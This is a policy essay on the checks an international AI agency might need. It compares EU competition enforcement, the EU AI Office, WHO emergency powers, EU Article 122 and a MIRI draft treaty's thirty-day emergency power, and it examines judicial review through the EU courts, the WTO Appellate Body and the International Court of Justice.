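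In competition cases the European Commission does nearly everything itself. If it suspects several truck makers of fixing prices, its officials can search their offices without warning, demand documents and interview staff. If the evidence looks strong, they send each company a statement of objections, which sets out the charges. Each company may read the case file, answer in writing and ask for an oral hearing. The commissioners then decide whether the company broke the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

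Several internal safeguards partly make up for the missing separation. Hearing officers, whose post the Commission created in 1982, run the oral hearings and settle disputes over deadlines and access to the file. They report directly to the competition commissioner and sit outside the department that investigates. In their final report, they tell the commissioners whether the company had a fair chance to defend itself. The Commission also has a team led by an economist that reviews cases, sometimes asks officials who aren't working on a case to look for weaknesses in it, and consults national competition authorities before a decision.

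None of these people can acquit a company. A hearing officer may find the procedure fair while privately thinking the case weak, and answers to the same commissioner who proposes the fine. Critics also object that the commissioners who decide have rarely attended the hearing. Wouter Wils, a Commission official who later became a hearing officer, warned in *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function in EC Antitrust Enforcement* (2004) that investigators tend to look for evidence that confirms their first suspicion, want to justify the work they have already done, and like to show that their office is active.

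Defenders answer that companies can go to the EU's courts, which may annul a decision or change a fine, and that officials who know an industry make better decisions than generalists would. Speed is a weaker defence, since the Commission opened its case on Google's shopping service in 2010 and did not impose the fine until 2017. Hearings, file access and internal reviews take time however many bodies conduct them. A combined AI agency would need the same safeguards to be fair, but it would lack the strongest one, court review, unless its members also accepted a court.

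### The AI Office

The EU has already extended this combined approach to AI. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which are models like those behind chatbots that can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, including preparing technical documentation and, for the most capable models, assessing risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

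Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI developers and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a breach of the EU AI Act or a refusal to give access to a model, it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

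The Act separates the steps only slightly. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, so people outside the Commission have a part in the fact-finding. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear the reply before it imposes a fine, though the Act itself creates no hearing officer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

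The office does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market by early December 2026. Four months would be very quick for either. It may already have used its milder powers, such as requesting documents, without the public knowing.

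## Emergency powers and the limits on an agency's head

An AI agency might need to stop a training run before its governing board could meet. Its treaty would therefore probably let someone, most likely the agency's head, act first and seek approval later. That removes prior approval, usually the strongest restraint on a head, so other controls have to replace it. A treaty can set them by settling six points:

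- Who declares the emergency. One official can decide within hours, while a board is slower but harder to capture. In ancient Rome a consul named a dictator for at most six months, so the man who held the emergency power was not the one who had declared a need for it.
- The test. Outsiders can check a measurable condition, such as the size of a training run, far more easily than a phrase like "security risk".
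- Whose advice comes first. If experts must give an opinion before the decision, the head will find it harder to invent an emergency, especially if the opinion is public.
- How long the measures last without a new decision.
- Who can end them early. If only the head can, a mistaken or malicious order runs its full course.
- Who reviews the decision afterwards, and whether the reviewer can annul it or only criticise it.

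### Health emergencies

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) has sole power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General must first consult an emergency committee of outside experts, but chooses its members and may reject their advice.

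After a declaration, the head issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel, testing and vaccines. These recommendations lapse after three months unless the head renews them, and governments are free to ignore them. The head also decides when the emergency is over, again after hearing the committee. One official can therefore start, extend and end an emergency, but this is more tolerable because that official can't issue binding orders.

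The 2022 outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox, showed that the head can declare an emergency that the committee has not recommended. In June, eleven members thought that the outbreak was not an emergency and three thought that it was. When they met again on 21 July, nine thought that it was not and six thought that it was. Two days later the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. At the press conference, a journalist said that this was the first declaration under the current rules that a committee had not recommended, and a senior WHO official agreed (WHO, 2022).

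Tedros described himself as a "tie-breaker", although the committee had split nine to six. A better argument for his decision is that the committee only advises, which is also why he refused to call the count a vote. The committee's report, which WHO (2022) released the same day, also supports his case. Members who wanted a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the test. The objectors said that the disease seemed mild and that cases had begun to level off in some countries. But many of their reasons concerned whether a declaration would help, so the experts and Tedros were partly answering different questions. The objectors worried that a declaration might stigmatise gay and bisexual men, the group with most of the cases.

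In October 2022 the emergency committee agreed by consensus that the mpox outbreak was still an emergency, according to PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). Tedros, the WHO Director-General, ended the emergency on 11 May 2023 (WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*). A veto for the experts might have delayed the declaration by three months, but they could only make him explain publicly why he had gone against most of them.

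The time limit has worked less well. The regulations bar temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second annual meeting of WHO's full membership after the declaration. Yet WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations more than a decade later, presumably on the view that each new set restarted the limit. The recommendations on COVID-19 also outlasted the limit. Few governments have complained, since polio is a real danger and the recommendations are not binding. If an AI agency could read its treaty the same way, it could keep renewing a three-month ban on some kind of research for ten years.

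### The amended health rules

In June 2024, WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations that create a second, higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025. The new level applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The disease must also require a rapid international response that involves whole governments.

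The head also declares this kind of emergency, after advice from the same sort of committee, and the recommendations are still not binding. The amendments create a committee of member states to help carry out the regulations, but it has no vote on declarations. The controls on the head are therefore almost unchanged.

The United States rejected the amendments to WHO's International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline after which silence counted as acceptance, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Italy and a few other countries also rejected them. A year earlier, under a different president, the State Department had praised the same text for "maintaining full respect for sovereignty of individual states", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. A government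 that distrusts an organisation may reject even a power to give advice. WHO can tolerate a few refusals, but an AI agency's emergency rules would fail if the country with the leading developers could opt out of them.

### Article 122 of the EU treaty

In the European Union, the nearest equivalent power belongs to national governments, acting through the Council. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, by qualified majority and on a proposal from the Commission, take measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies such as energy run short. The European Parliament's research service explains that these measures do not count as legislation (EPRS, 2025), and Parliament has no vote on them. The article requires no expert advice and sets no time limit.

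The Council has often added a time limit itself. Its cap on gas prices, adopted in December 2022 for one year, was extended once and lapsed in January 2025. But the article did not require an expiry date, so the Council could omit one that it thought would be inconvenient.

In 2022 the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets under a sanction that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so any one of them could release the money by refusing. On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to forbid the return of the assets, which Euronews (2025) put at €210 billion. LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025) reports that 25 governments voted for the measure and two against, and that countries such as Hungary lost their veto. The freeze no longer expires if a government refuses to renew it, so governments that want to end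 it have to find the votes for a new decision.

*From Security to Economics* (2025), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the freeze is effectively permanent and violates the EU treaties because its main purpose is foreign policy. The Council justified the freeze by citing the serious economic risks of Russia's aggression. Euronews reported another motive, a fear that the United States might seek control of the money and use it in a settlement with Moscow. That motive sounds much more like foreign policy than economics, although a defender of the freeze could reply that European taxpayers would have to replace whatever Ukraine lost.

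The legal argument leaves out the risk of retaliation. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute, warned that governments strongly opposed to the move may block other decisions that still need unanimity. Article 122 also allows little democratic control or openness. An AI agency that used an emergency clause to get around one member's veto would risk retaliation too, and the outvoted member might be one whose data centres it needed to inspect.

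### Parliament's lawsuit over defence loans

The European Parliament is already challenging an earlier use of Article 122. In May 2025 the Council used it to create SAFE, a programme of up to €150 billion in loans for buying weapons. On 20 August Parliament decided to ask the Court of Justice to annul the programme, arguing that it rests on the wrong legal basis. Critics on Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that SAFE reshapes European defence for the long term and so needs more democratic legitimacy than an emergency clause can provide. The Commission considers Article 122 the "sole and appropriate legal basis", according to Eunews.

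The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, expects it to uphold the loans, but also sees the case as a sign that emergency procedures are becoming normal. She lists urgency, exceptional circumstances, temporariness and solidarity among the conditions for using the clause. Defence loans fit the urgency condition better than the temporariness condition.

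Whatever the Court decides will have little effect on this round of lending. Parliament itself asked that the programme continue until the judgment, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Brussels approved Hungary's €5.4 billion loan in October 2026, as the first round ended (Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026)). A court that takes more than a year to rule can set rules for the next emergency but can hardly restrain the current one. If an AI agency wrongly stopped a developer's training run, the developer would have lost its lead by the time such a court ruled, so compensation might be worth more to it than annulment.

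### Why some emergency powers become permanent

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen has tried to explain why organisations keep some emergency powers and lose others. His 2019 book on the subject is based on six case studies from the UN Security Council, the EU and WHO. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) writes that such bodies stretch the limits of their competence in a crisis and may infringe the rights of those they govern. Afterwards, supporters try to make the new powers permanent, which he calls a ratchet, while opponents try to roll them back.

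He argues that the outcome depends on which side makes the more convincing case about proportionality, meaning whether the measures suited the danger, whether milder ones would have worked, and whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The powers tend to last if supporters can defend the measures on these grounds, but opponents can usually restrict measures that look excessive.

Kreuder-Sonnen's book examines two WHO cases. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO warned travellers away from places such as Toronto and Hong Kong, although it had no clear authority to do so over the objections of the governments concerned. The outbreak ended within months, and in 2005 the members wrote many of the new powers into the health regulations. In 2009 WHO declared swine flu a pandemic, but the disease proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with vaccines they did not need. The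 backlash led to several restrictions on WHO's authority, according to *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, Kreuder-Sonnen's summary of the book in E-International Relations.

Part of the anger over swine flu was about secrecy. WHO had hidden the names of its emergency committee's members until the pandemic was over, and journalists found that some of its flu advisers had ties to drug companies. The scandal led to a lasting control that takes almost no time. WHO now publishes the members' names, and before the mpox committee met in July 2022, officials asked each member about conflicts of interest and recorded that they had found none.

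The other cases concern terrorism and the euro crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Vabulas (2020), reviewing the book in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, calls this ruling by decree, because the Council normally relied on states' consent when making general rules. The Council also made states freeze the assets of people on a list of suspects, who at first had no way to contest their listing. It added some safeguards after years of protests and lawsuits. In the euro crisis, by contrast, the EU's temporary rescue fund became permanent, with strict conditions on the governments that borrow from it.

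The theory fits these cases well, but it is hard to test because an observer can usually tell which side had the better argument only by looking at which side won. SARS and swine flu also differed in who bore the cost. In the swine flu case, rich governments had paid for the unused vaccines and had the influence to complain. Six cases are too few to separate these explanations.

If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, a head who halts AI training will have trouble showing that the halt was proportionate, because people judge proportionality by the harm they can see and a successful halt prevents that harm. A justified order may look like an overreaction, while a head who exaggerated the danger can claim that the order prevented it. An independent technical report, written before the order expires, would help outsiders distinguish a justified order from an unjustified one.

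In *WHO decides on the exception*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn of an "emergency trap", in which an organisation that already has emergency powers meets fewer obstacles when it presents another problem as a global threat. WHO's record is fairly reassuring. It declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and its committee on MERS, a deadly respiratory disease, met ten times without a declaration. But WHO gains little power from declaring an emergency, and an agency that could switch off data centres would be more tempted to declare one.

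### The thirty-day power in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the Director-General a thirty-day power to change training limits and related rules, and the same six points show what is missing from it.

| Control | WHO | EU Article 122 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Director-General | Council, by qualified majority | Director-General |
| Test | Extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a joint response | Measure "appropriate to the economic situation" | Inaction "poses a security risk" |
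| Advice | Expert committee | None required | None required |
| Duration | Three months, renewable | No limit in the article | Thirty days, then council approval |
| Who can end it early | Director-General | Council | Probably either council member |
| Later review | Expert panel, without power to annul | Court of Justice | None specified |

The test is weak because almost any delay in AI could pose some security risk. The draft doesn't require the head to give reasons, choose the mildest measure that would work, or consult anyone, even the secretariat's own division for technical reviews.

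The article does not bar successive orders, so twelve thirty-day orders could cover 360 days. The draft is ambiguous about whether the United States or China could stop this. One clause gives each council member a veto over the secretariat's decisions, but another provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". The commentary supports the veto, since it describes the secretariat's quick decisions as surviving only if no council member objects.

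If the veto applies from the first day, either government could block repeated orders, but it could also cancel a justified order at once to protect its own developer. If the veto applies only after thirty days, the head could keep reissuing an order that one of the two governments opposed. Recalling the head would require both governments' consent, and recall is a crude remedy, as the OPCW's members showed when they dismissed their head in 2002. Countries outside the council have no veto in either case, so a laboratory in Brazil or Korea could face a year of temporary limits that no government had approved.

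The head may raise the training limits as well as lower them, which is a less obvious gap. Lowering a limit by mistake delays developers by a month, but raising one may let somebody build a model that the treaty was meant to prevent, and that model will still exist when the old limit returns. At the speed the draft assumes, about 3,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's upper limit, in thirty days. A head who favoured one country could therefore help it greatly with a single order.

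Both gaps are easy to close. The treaty could let the head tighten limits alone but require the council's consent to loosen them. It could also forbid a second order on the same grounds unless the council had approved the first. A head could still claim the grounds were new, so the rule would work better if the head had to publish them, leaving out dangerous technical detail. Neither change would limit the secretariat's open-ended power to pause training runs.

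### Speed and automatic expiry

The case for letting the head act alone is strong. Scher and colleagues count rapid decisions among the benefits of their structure, and AI could produce emergencies that last hours. If researchers published a method that made training ten times as efficient, a run of 10²³ operations that inspectors had already approved could produce a model as capable as one trained at the treaty's upper limit. A cluster of 1,600 H100 chips could finish that run in about 17 hours. The Test Ban Treaty allows 96 hours for approving an inspection, which would be too long.

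In an emergency, the agency's head has to decide quickly, but the order can be temporary. If a halt expires after thirty days, the head can still impose it immediately, and the council has a month to study the evidence. Experts can also give their advice after the order, perhaps within three days. People who want speed and people who fear a permanent emergency can therefore agree on most of these rules, unless they also want the head to make the final decision.

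Automatic expiry can end an emergency order while the danger remains. In the MIRI draft, an order lasts past the thirtieth day only if both council members approve, so a government that hosts a dangerous project can wait for the order to lapse. Making extensions easier would prevent this, but it would also make a permanent emergency more likely.

South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to prolong the longer it lasts. The emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A majority of the Assembly's members can extend it once, for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60%. An AI agency with a board of fifteen could let its head act alone for thirty days, require eight votes for the first extension and ten for any later one, and exclude the country that hosts the project from the vote. A council of two governments could not set graduated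 thresholds like these, because it could only require the consent of one government or both.

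## Review by courts: the EU and the WTO

A thirty-day limit on emergency orders does little to restrain an agency if its head can keep reissuing an expired order and nobody has authority to declare it void. In a national system, a court would usually do that through judicial review, its power to test an official decision against the law and annul it. Few international bodies are subject to such a court. The EU's institutions are, and companies and governments often bring cases against them. The WTO also had a powerful court, which judged governments rather than the organisation itself, until the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

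### What judicial review requires

Suppose an AI agency has halted a Korean company's training run for the fourth month in a row. The agency will probably be immune from suit in national courts, so the treaty must give another court jurisdiction over it. The company must also have the right to sue. If only governments can bring cases, the company has to persuade the Korean government, which may want the agency's goodwill for something else.

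The judges then need a legal standard for reviewing the order. They could easily apply a rule that bars a second order on the same grounds, but they could do little with the test in the MIRI draft, whose only criterion is whether inaction would pose a security risk. The agency must also obey the judgment, and relief must come soon enough to help the company. A company gains very little if it wins after two years, or if it receives an identical order the day after it wins.

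### Who may sue in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union consists of two courts. Companies and individuals start in the General Court and can appeal on points of law to the higher court, the Court of Justice. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the judges annul a measure if the institution lacked the power to adopt it, broke an essential procedural rule, broke EU law in some other way, or misused its powers. Misuse of powers means using a power for a purpose other than its intended one, which is the plainest form of abuse. It is very hard to prove because the judges want objective and consistent evidence of the officials' real purpose. An applicant with a good case usually does better by challenging the procedure or the facts.

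National governments, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge almost any binding EU measure without showing that it harmed them. Private applicants can challenge a decision addressed to them, such as a fine, but otherwise they must normally show that the measure concerns them "directly and individually". The Court defined "individually" in 1963, when Plaumann, a fruit importer, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany cut its duty on clementines. Plaumann lost because anybody could start importing clementines, so nothing distinguished the firm from other potential importers.

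Under this test, the more people a measure harms, the harder it is for any one of them to sue. In 2021 families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak, but the Court turned them away because climate change affects everybody. The Lisbon Treaty had relaxed the test in 2009, but only for some rules that are not legislation. People can also sue in a national court, which can't annul an EU measure but may ask the Court of Justice whether the measure is valid.

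If an AI agency copied these rules, a company could challenge an order to halt its own training run, but probably not a lower training limit for everyone. Private lawsuits would therefore help much more against selective enforcement than against an agency that slowly expands its mandate. A member state would have to challenge that expansion, or an organ of the agency with a stake in the outcome, as the European Parliament had when the Council bypassed it over defence loans.

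### Fines, damages and delay

The EU's judges can raise, reduce or cancel a competition fine, but they have almost never raised one. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates that shut out a rival. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's economic analysis was flawed. The Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in October 2024, more than fifteen years after the original decision. Few governments have let judges examine an international body's economic analysis so closely, but the case lasted several times as long as modern AI chatbots have existed.

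Compensation for unlawful decisions is harder to get. In 2001 the Commission wrongly blocked a merger between two French makers of electrical equipment, Schneider and Legrand. Schneider won an annulment the following year, sold Legrand anyway, and claimed about €1.66 billion for its losses. The courts eventually allowed only some of its costs from the reopened merger proceedings. If an AI agency's treaty relies on damages to remedy mistaken halts, it should specify which losses count and who pays, because without such rules judges have been reluctant to make public bodies pay for errors of judgment.

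It is hard to say how often applicants win. The General Court received 364 new annulment actions in 2025, more than a third of its new cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). These statistics do not include a success rate, and a low rate could mean that the institutions behave well, that the judges defer to them, or that many applicants bring weak cases to buy time.

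The figures on speed are clearer. A case that ended in a judgment took 18.6 months on average, or 32.5 months if it concerned competition. (The first figure counts 404 nearly identical cases about parliamentary pensions as one.) Applicants can ask the court to suspend a measure while a case is pending, but of the 39 such requests that ended in 2025, the court granted one and dismissed 28. It decided 14 requests for a faster procedure and granted three.

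An AI developer that was losing its lead to a rival would probably also be refused a suspension. An applicant must show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and the court rarely accepts financial loss as irreparable because money can make up for it later. The court can choose to rule quickly, though. In 2022 it took less than five months to uphold the EU's ban on RT France, a Russian state broadcaster.

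### How far judges defer to experts

Critics say the EU courts defer too much on technical questions. When a decision involves complex science or economics, the judges generally ask whether the institution made a manifest error, not whether they would have decided the same way. How they apply this test in practice varies a good deal.

In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for animal feed, because it might breed bacteria that resist drugs used on people. The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. Pfizer sued and lost in 2002. The judges held that the Council could act before the science was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It could reject its experts' advice only if it gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. An agency halting AI training would also have to act on evidence that was suggestive at best. Under the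 same standard, it would have wide discretion but would have to give scientific reasons for its decision.

Judges have gone further in a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment. In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's classification of some powdered forms as a suspected cause of cancer, partly because the experts had used an unsuitable figure for the density of the particles in a key study. In August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the experts had not considered everything relevant, but said that the General Court had gone too far in reviewing the science. Even the judges are evidently unsure how far such review may go.

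The treaties themselves place most of the EU's foreign and security policy outside the Court's jurisdiction, with an exception for sanctions on named people and companies. The judges received 105 new sanctions cases in 2025, up from 63 the year before, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) attributed 84 of the 105 to measures connected with Russia's war against Ukraine. Applicants complain that the judges let the Council rely on press articles and other public material. An AI agency could describe nearly all its decisions as both technical and a matter of security, so its treaty should probably specify how closely the court reviews them.

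### Kadi

The best-known test of the EU courts is the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden. Every state had to freeze the assets of those listed. The EU did so by regulation, and Kadi lost access to his property there without a hearing or an explanation. He couldn't sue the Security Council, so he sued the EU institutions that had carried out its decision.

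He lost at first, in 2005, when the Court of First Instance held that it had almost no power to review the regulation, because the EU had been obliged to adopt it and reviewing it would mean judging the Security Council. In September 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed, saying that it was reviewing an EU act, not the UN resolution behind it, and that every EU act must respect fundamental rights. Since nobody had told Kadi what the evidence against him was, he could not defend himself, and the judges could not tell whether the freeze was justified. They annulled the regulation as it applied to him but left it in force for up to three months to give the institutions time to correct the procedure.

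The Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, received his comments and listed him again before the three months were over. One of the reasons was that he had held shares in a Bosnian bank where people might have planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. Kadi sued again, and in 2010 the General Court annulled the new listing. *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), a note by lawyers for the Council of the European Union, called the court's examination a "full and rigorous review". The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed.

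The Court of Justice dismissed their appeals in July 2013, though on different grounds. *Commission v. Kadi*, a legal summary of the judgment, explains that Kadi knew the accusations by then and that most were detailed enough to answer. But after he answered them, the authorities produced nothing to support them. The Court examined each reason and found no evidence for any, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013). The Commission had not withheld evidence, because it had only the UN's summary.

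This was a remarkable victory for one man over the Security Council's list, but it did him little practical good. His European assets stayed frozen for about eleven years. The freeze ended because the UN committee removed him from the list in October 2012, after a review by its new Ombudsperson. The Court gave its final judgment nine months later.

A European developer could use the same route against an AI agency. If the EU passed a regulation to carry out the agency's order, the developer could challenge the regulation, and the agency would have to give the EU evidence that would hold up in court. This might be the only judicial check on the agency. The serious drawback is that if European judges can release a European developer from an order to halt, American and Chinese courts may do the same for their own companies, and the agency's rules will be weakest where courts most favor local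 industry. Yves Bot, one of the Court's advisers, had recommended a lighter review in Kadi's second case, partly because the Security Council has the main responsibility for international peace. The Court did not follow his recommendation, but his argument would be more persuasive to someone who expects a single illegal training run to cause a catastrophe.

### Why Washington turned against the WTO's judges

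The WTO's Appellate Body heard appeals against expert panels' rulings on whether a government had broken the trade rules. It could not annul an act of the WTO's Director-General or its councils, and no company could bring a case. It is therefore a poor guide to how judges would control an agency, though its history shows clearly how a member can get rid of judges.

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. Because of reverse consensus, a losing government could not block their rulings. Governments that lost usually changed the offending law, or at least enough of it to satisfy the winner. For more than twenty years, the system therefore met the last requirement of judicial review, compliance with rulings, better than most international courts do.

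American governments of both parties came to believe that the judges were exceeding their powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists several procedural complaints, including that the judges missed their deadline for decisions, let colleagues whose terms had expired finish cases, and reviewed panels' findings of fact when they had authority only over law. At the end of 2026 the United States was still making this case, claiming to have identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

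The dispute that mattered most was over "zeroing", a way of calculating how far below their normal price foreign companies sell. Suppose a foreign steel maker normally charges $100 a tonne, but sells one tonne in America for $90 and another for $110. On average it has not undercut its normal price. Under zeroing, American officials count the undercutting on the second sale as zero instead of minus $10, so they find $10 of undercutting on $200 of sales and can impose a 5% duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against versions of this method. The United States replied that the anti-dumping agreement requires judges to accept a government's reading if the text permits more than one, and that the judges had treated the reading they preferred as the only possible one.

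That complaint had some substance. A few WTO panels also thought that the text permitted some forms of zeroing, and the Appellate Body overruled them. Its defenders answer that zeroing does not meet the agreement's requirement of a "fair comparison" of prices, and that the Appellate Body missed deadlines because cases had grown and it had too few judges. WTO members could lawfully correct the Appellate Body, since three quarters of them can adopt a binding interpretation of the agreements. They never did so, and because they were so used to deciding by consensus, the United States could not expect them to use this power for the first time in its favour.

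### How the court lost its judges

Appointments to the Appellate Body also needed consensus, so the United States could block them alone. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016, citing his decisions. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The number of judges fell as terms ran out, and on 11 December 2019 only one remained, when three were needed to hear an appeal. The last judge's term ended a year later, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a summary by Japan's trade ministry (METI). The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

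A WTO panel's ruling takes no effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block it indefinitely by appealing to a court that has no judges. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, counted more than thirty such appeals by July 2026. Developing countries, including India, Indonesia and Pakistan, had filed more than half of them, so many other governments have used a loophole that the United States created.

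The United States used it too. In January 2026 a panel ruled for China against American tax credits for clean energy projects built with American materials. The United States did not dispute that the credits broke the rules. It argued only that they protected public morals, but the panel rejected this defense. The United States appealed on 23 February, and the next day it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to fill the court's vacancies. Naidu, who works for a think tank of developing countries, sees this as proof that powerful members can arrange to escape punishment. She adds that restoring the court would not be enough, because the final sanction is a retaliatory tariff, which a small economy can't use to hurt a large one.

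In November 2025 even the EU, the court's most active defender, appealed a ruling in a dispute with Indonesia when nobody could hear the appeal. The EU (2026) said that the panel had made serious errors, that the EU had repeatedly invited Indonesia to agree to arbitration, and that it would give more detail "when an appeal instance becomes available". These reasons are understandable, but the ruling still had no effect.

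### The substitute court and the stalled reform

The arbitration that Indonesia declined is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, set up in 2020. Its participants agree not to appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and to accept a ruling by three arbitrators from a pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 raised the membership to 62, covering 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The count treats the EU and its 27 states as separate members. Members include China, Japan, Britain and Brazil.

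The arrangement applies only when both sides belong to it, so Brazil cannot use it in a case against the United States. The United States has refused to join and says that the arbitrators repeat the old court's overreach, while India objects that a group of willing members undermines the WTO's consensus, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. The arrangement has also handled few appeals. It works reasonably well among governments that wanted a court anyway, but it leaves out the governments whose resistance was the problem.

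Efforts to restore the full court have failed so far. In 2022, WTO members promised to have a working system by the end of 2024, but they missed the deadline. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), the only reported convergence is on easier access for developing countries, and no movement on that has been reported since December 2024. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States refused again. The WTO records that members have resumed information sessions, including one in October on making panel reports final. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expected the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years, and nothing since then suggests that their forecast was too pessimistic.

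### What the International Court of Justice can do

The International Court of Justice in The Hague settles disputes between states, so nobody can sue an international organisation there. But the Court can give an advisory opinion when the UN General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised body asks for one, and it has occasionally used such an opinion to decide whether an organisation acted lawfully.

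The most instructive example for an AI agency is a dispute over seats on a committee. In 1959 the assembly of the UN's new shipping organisation elected its Maritime Safety Committee, which by treaty had to include at least eight of the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth, but the assembly chose neither, because European governments regarded the two countries' fleets as foreign ships under flags of convenience. The Court advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that the committee was unlawful, and the assembly dissolved it and elected a new one. An AI agency could easily face a similar dispute over which states count as leaders in AI.

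Compliance was voluntary, though. In 1962 the Court advised, again by nine votes to five, that the costs of peacekeeping in Congo and the Middle East were lawful UN expenses that members had to share, but France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. The Court had presumed that an action was within the UN's powers if it served one of the UN's purposes, which is a generous test because those purposes are so broad. An organisation is also unlikely to request an opinion it expects to dislike, and a minority on its board can't force it to.

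Court review is stronger in aviation. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can decide disputes between states about the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, and either state may appeal to the International Court of Justice. The council consists of 36 governments, so this is a rare case of judges reviewing a political body. India brought the first appeal, against Pakistan, in 1971. In 2020 the Court rejected appeals by Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in their dispute with Qatar over closed airspace. They had complained that the council voted by secret ballot, without discussion and without giving reasons, but the Court found that this did not make the procedure unfair. In 2025 Russia appealed against the council's finding that Russia was responsible for shooting down Flight MH17 over Ukraine.

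The aviation model has obvious weaknesses. Airlines can't appeal, the Court has been lenient about procedure, and it has handled only a few cases in eighty years. But the United States and China both belong to the Chicago Convention, and neither has come close to accepting a court like the EU's. A clause that let states appeal compliance findings to the Court would be a smaller commitment than joining such a court, and it would protect an AI agency's members more than any of the three published drafts would.

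### Appointing judges who can't be starved out

The WTO requires consensus for appointments, and EU governments must likewise agree unanimously on judges. But the two systems differ in an important way when governments fail to agree.

| Court | Who appoints the judges | If nobody agrees on a successor |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | All 27 governments, by agreement, for six years | The judge stays |
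| International Court of Justice | Majorities in the UN General Assembly and Security Council, with no veto, for nine years | The judge stays |
| WTO Appellate Body | All members, by consensus, for four years | The seat falls vacant |

If Appellate Body members had stayed in office until their successors arrived, blocking the successors would only have prolonged the terms of judges the United States already disliked. The statute of the International Court of Justice also explicitly requires departing judges to finish cases they have begun, and a similar provision would have removed one of the US complaints. A second remedy is to make the first ruling final whenever the appeals court can't sit, so that a losing party could not block a ruling by appealing to a court unable to hear the case.

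Neither rule would necessarily have saved the WTO's court. A government determined to escape could have ignored the rulings, withheld money or left the organisation. But those steps are conspicuous and have serious consequences, while declining to join a consensus at a monthly meeting has almost none, and the United States has now done it more than a hundred times. The rules also carry a risk, because a judge who can stay indefinitely may be tempted to please whichever government is blocking the successor. A long single term would reduce that temptation, as would having, say, a panel of senior judges from other courts fill the seat if governments have not agreed on a successor within six months.

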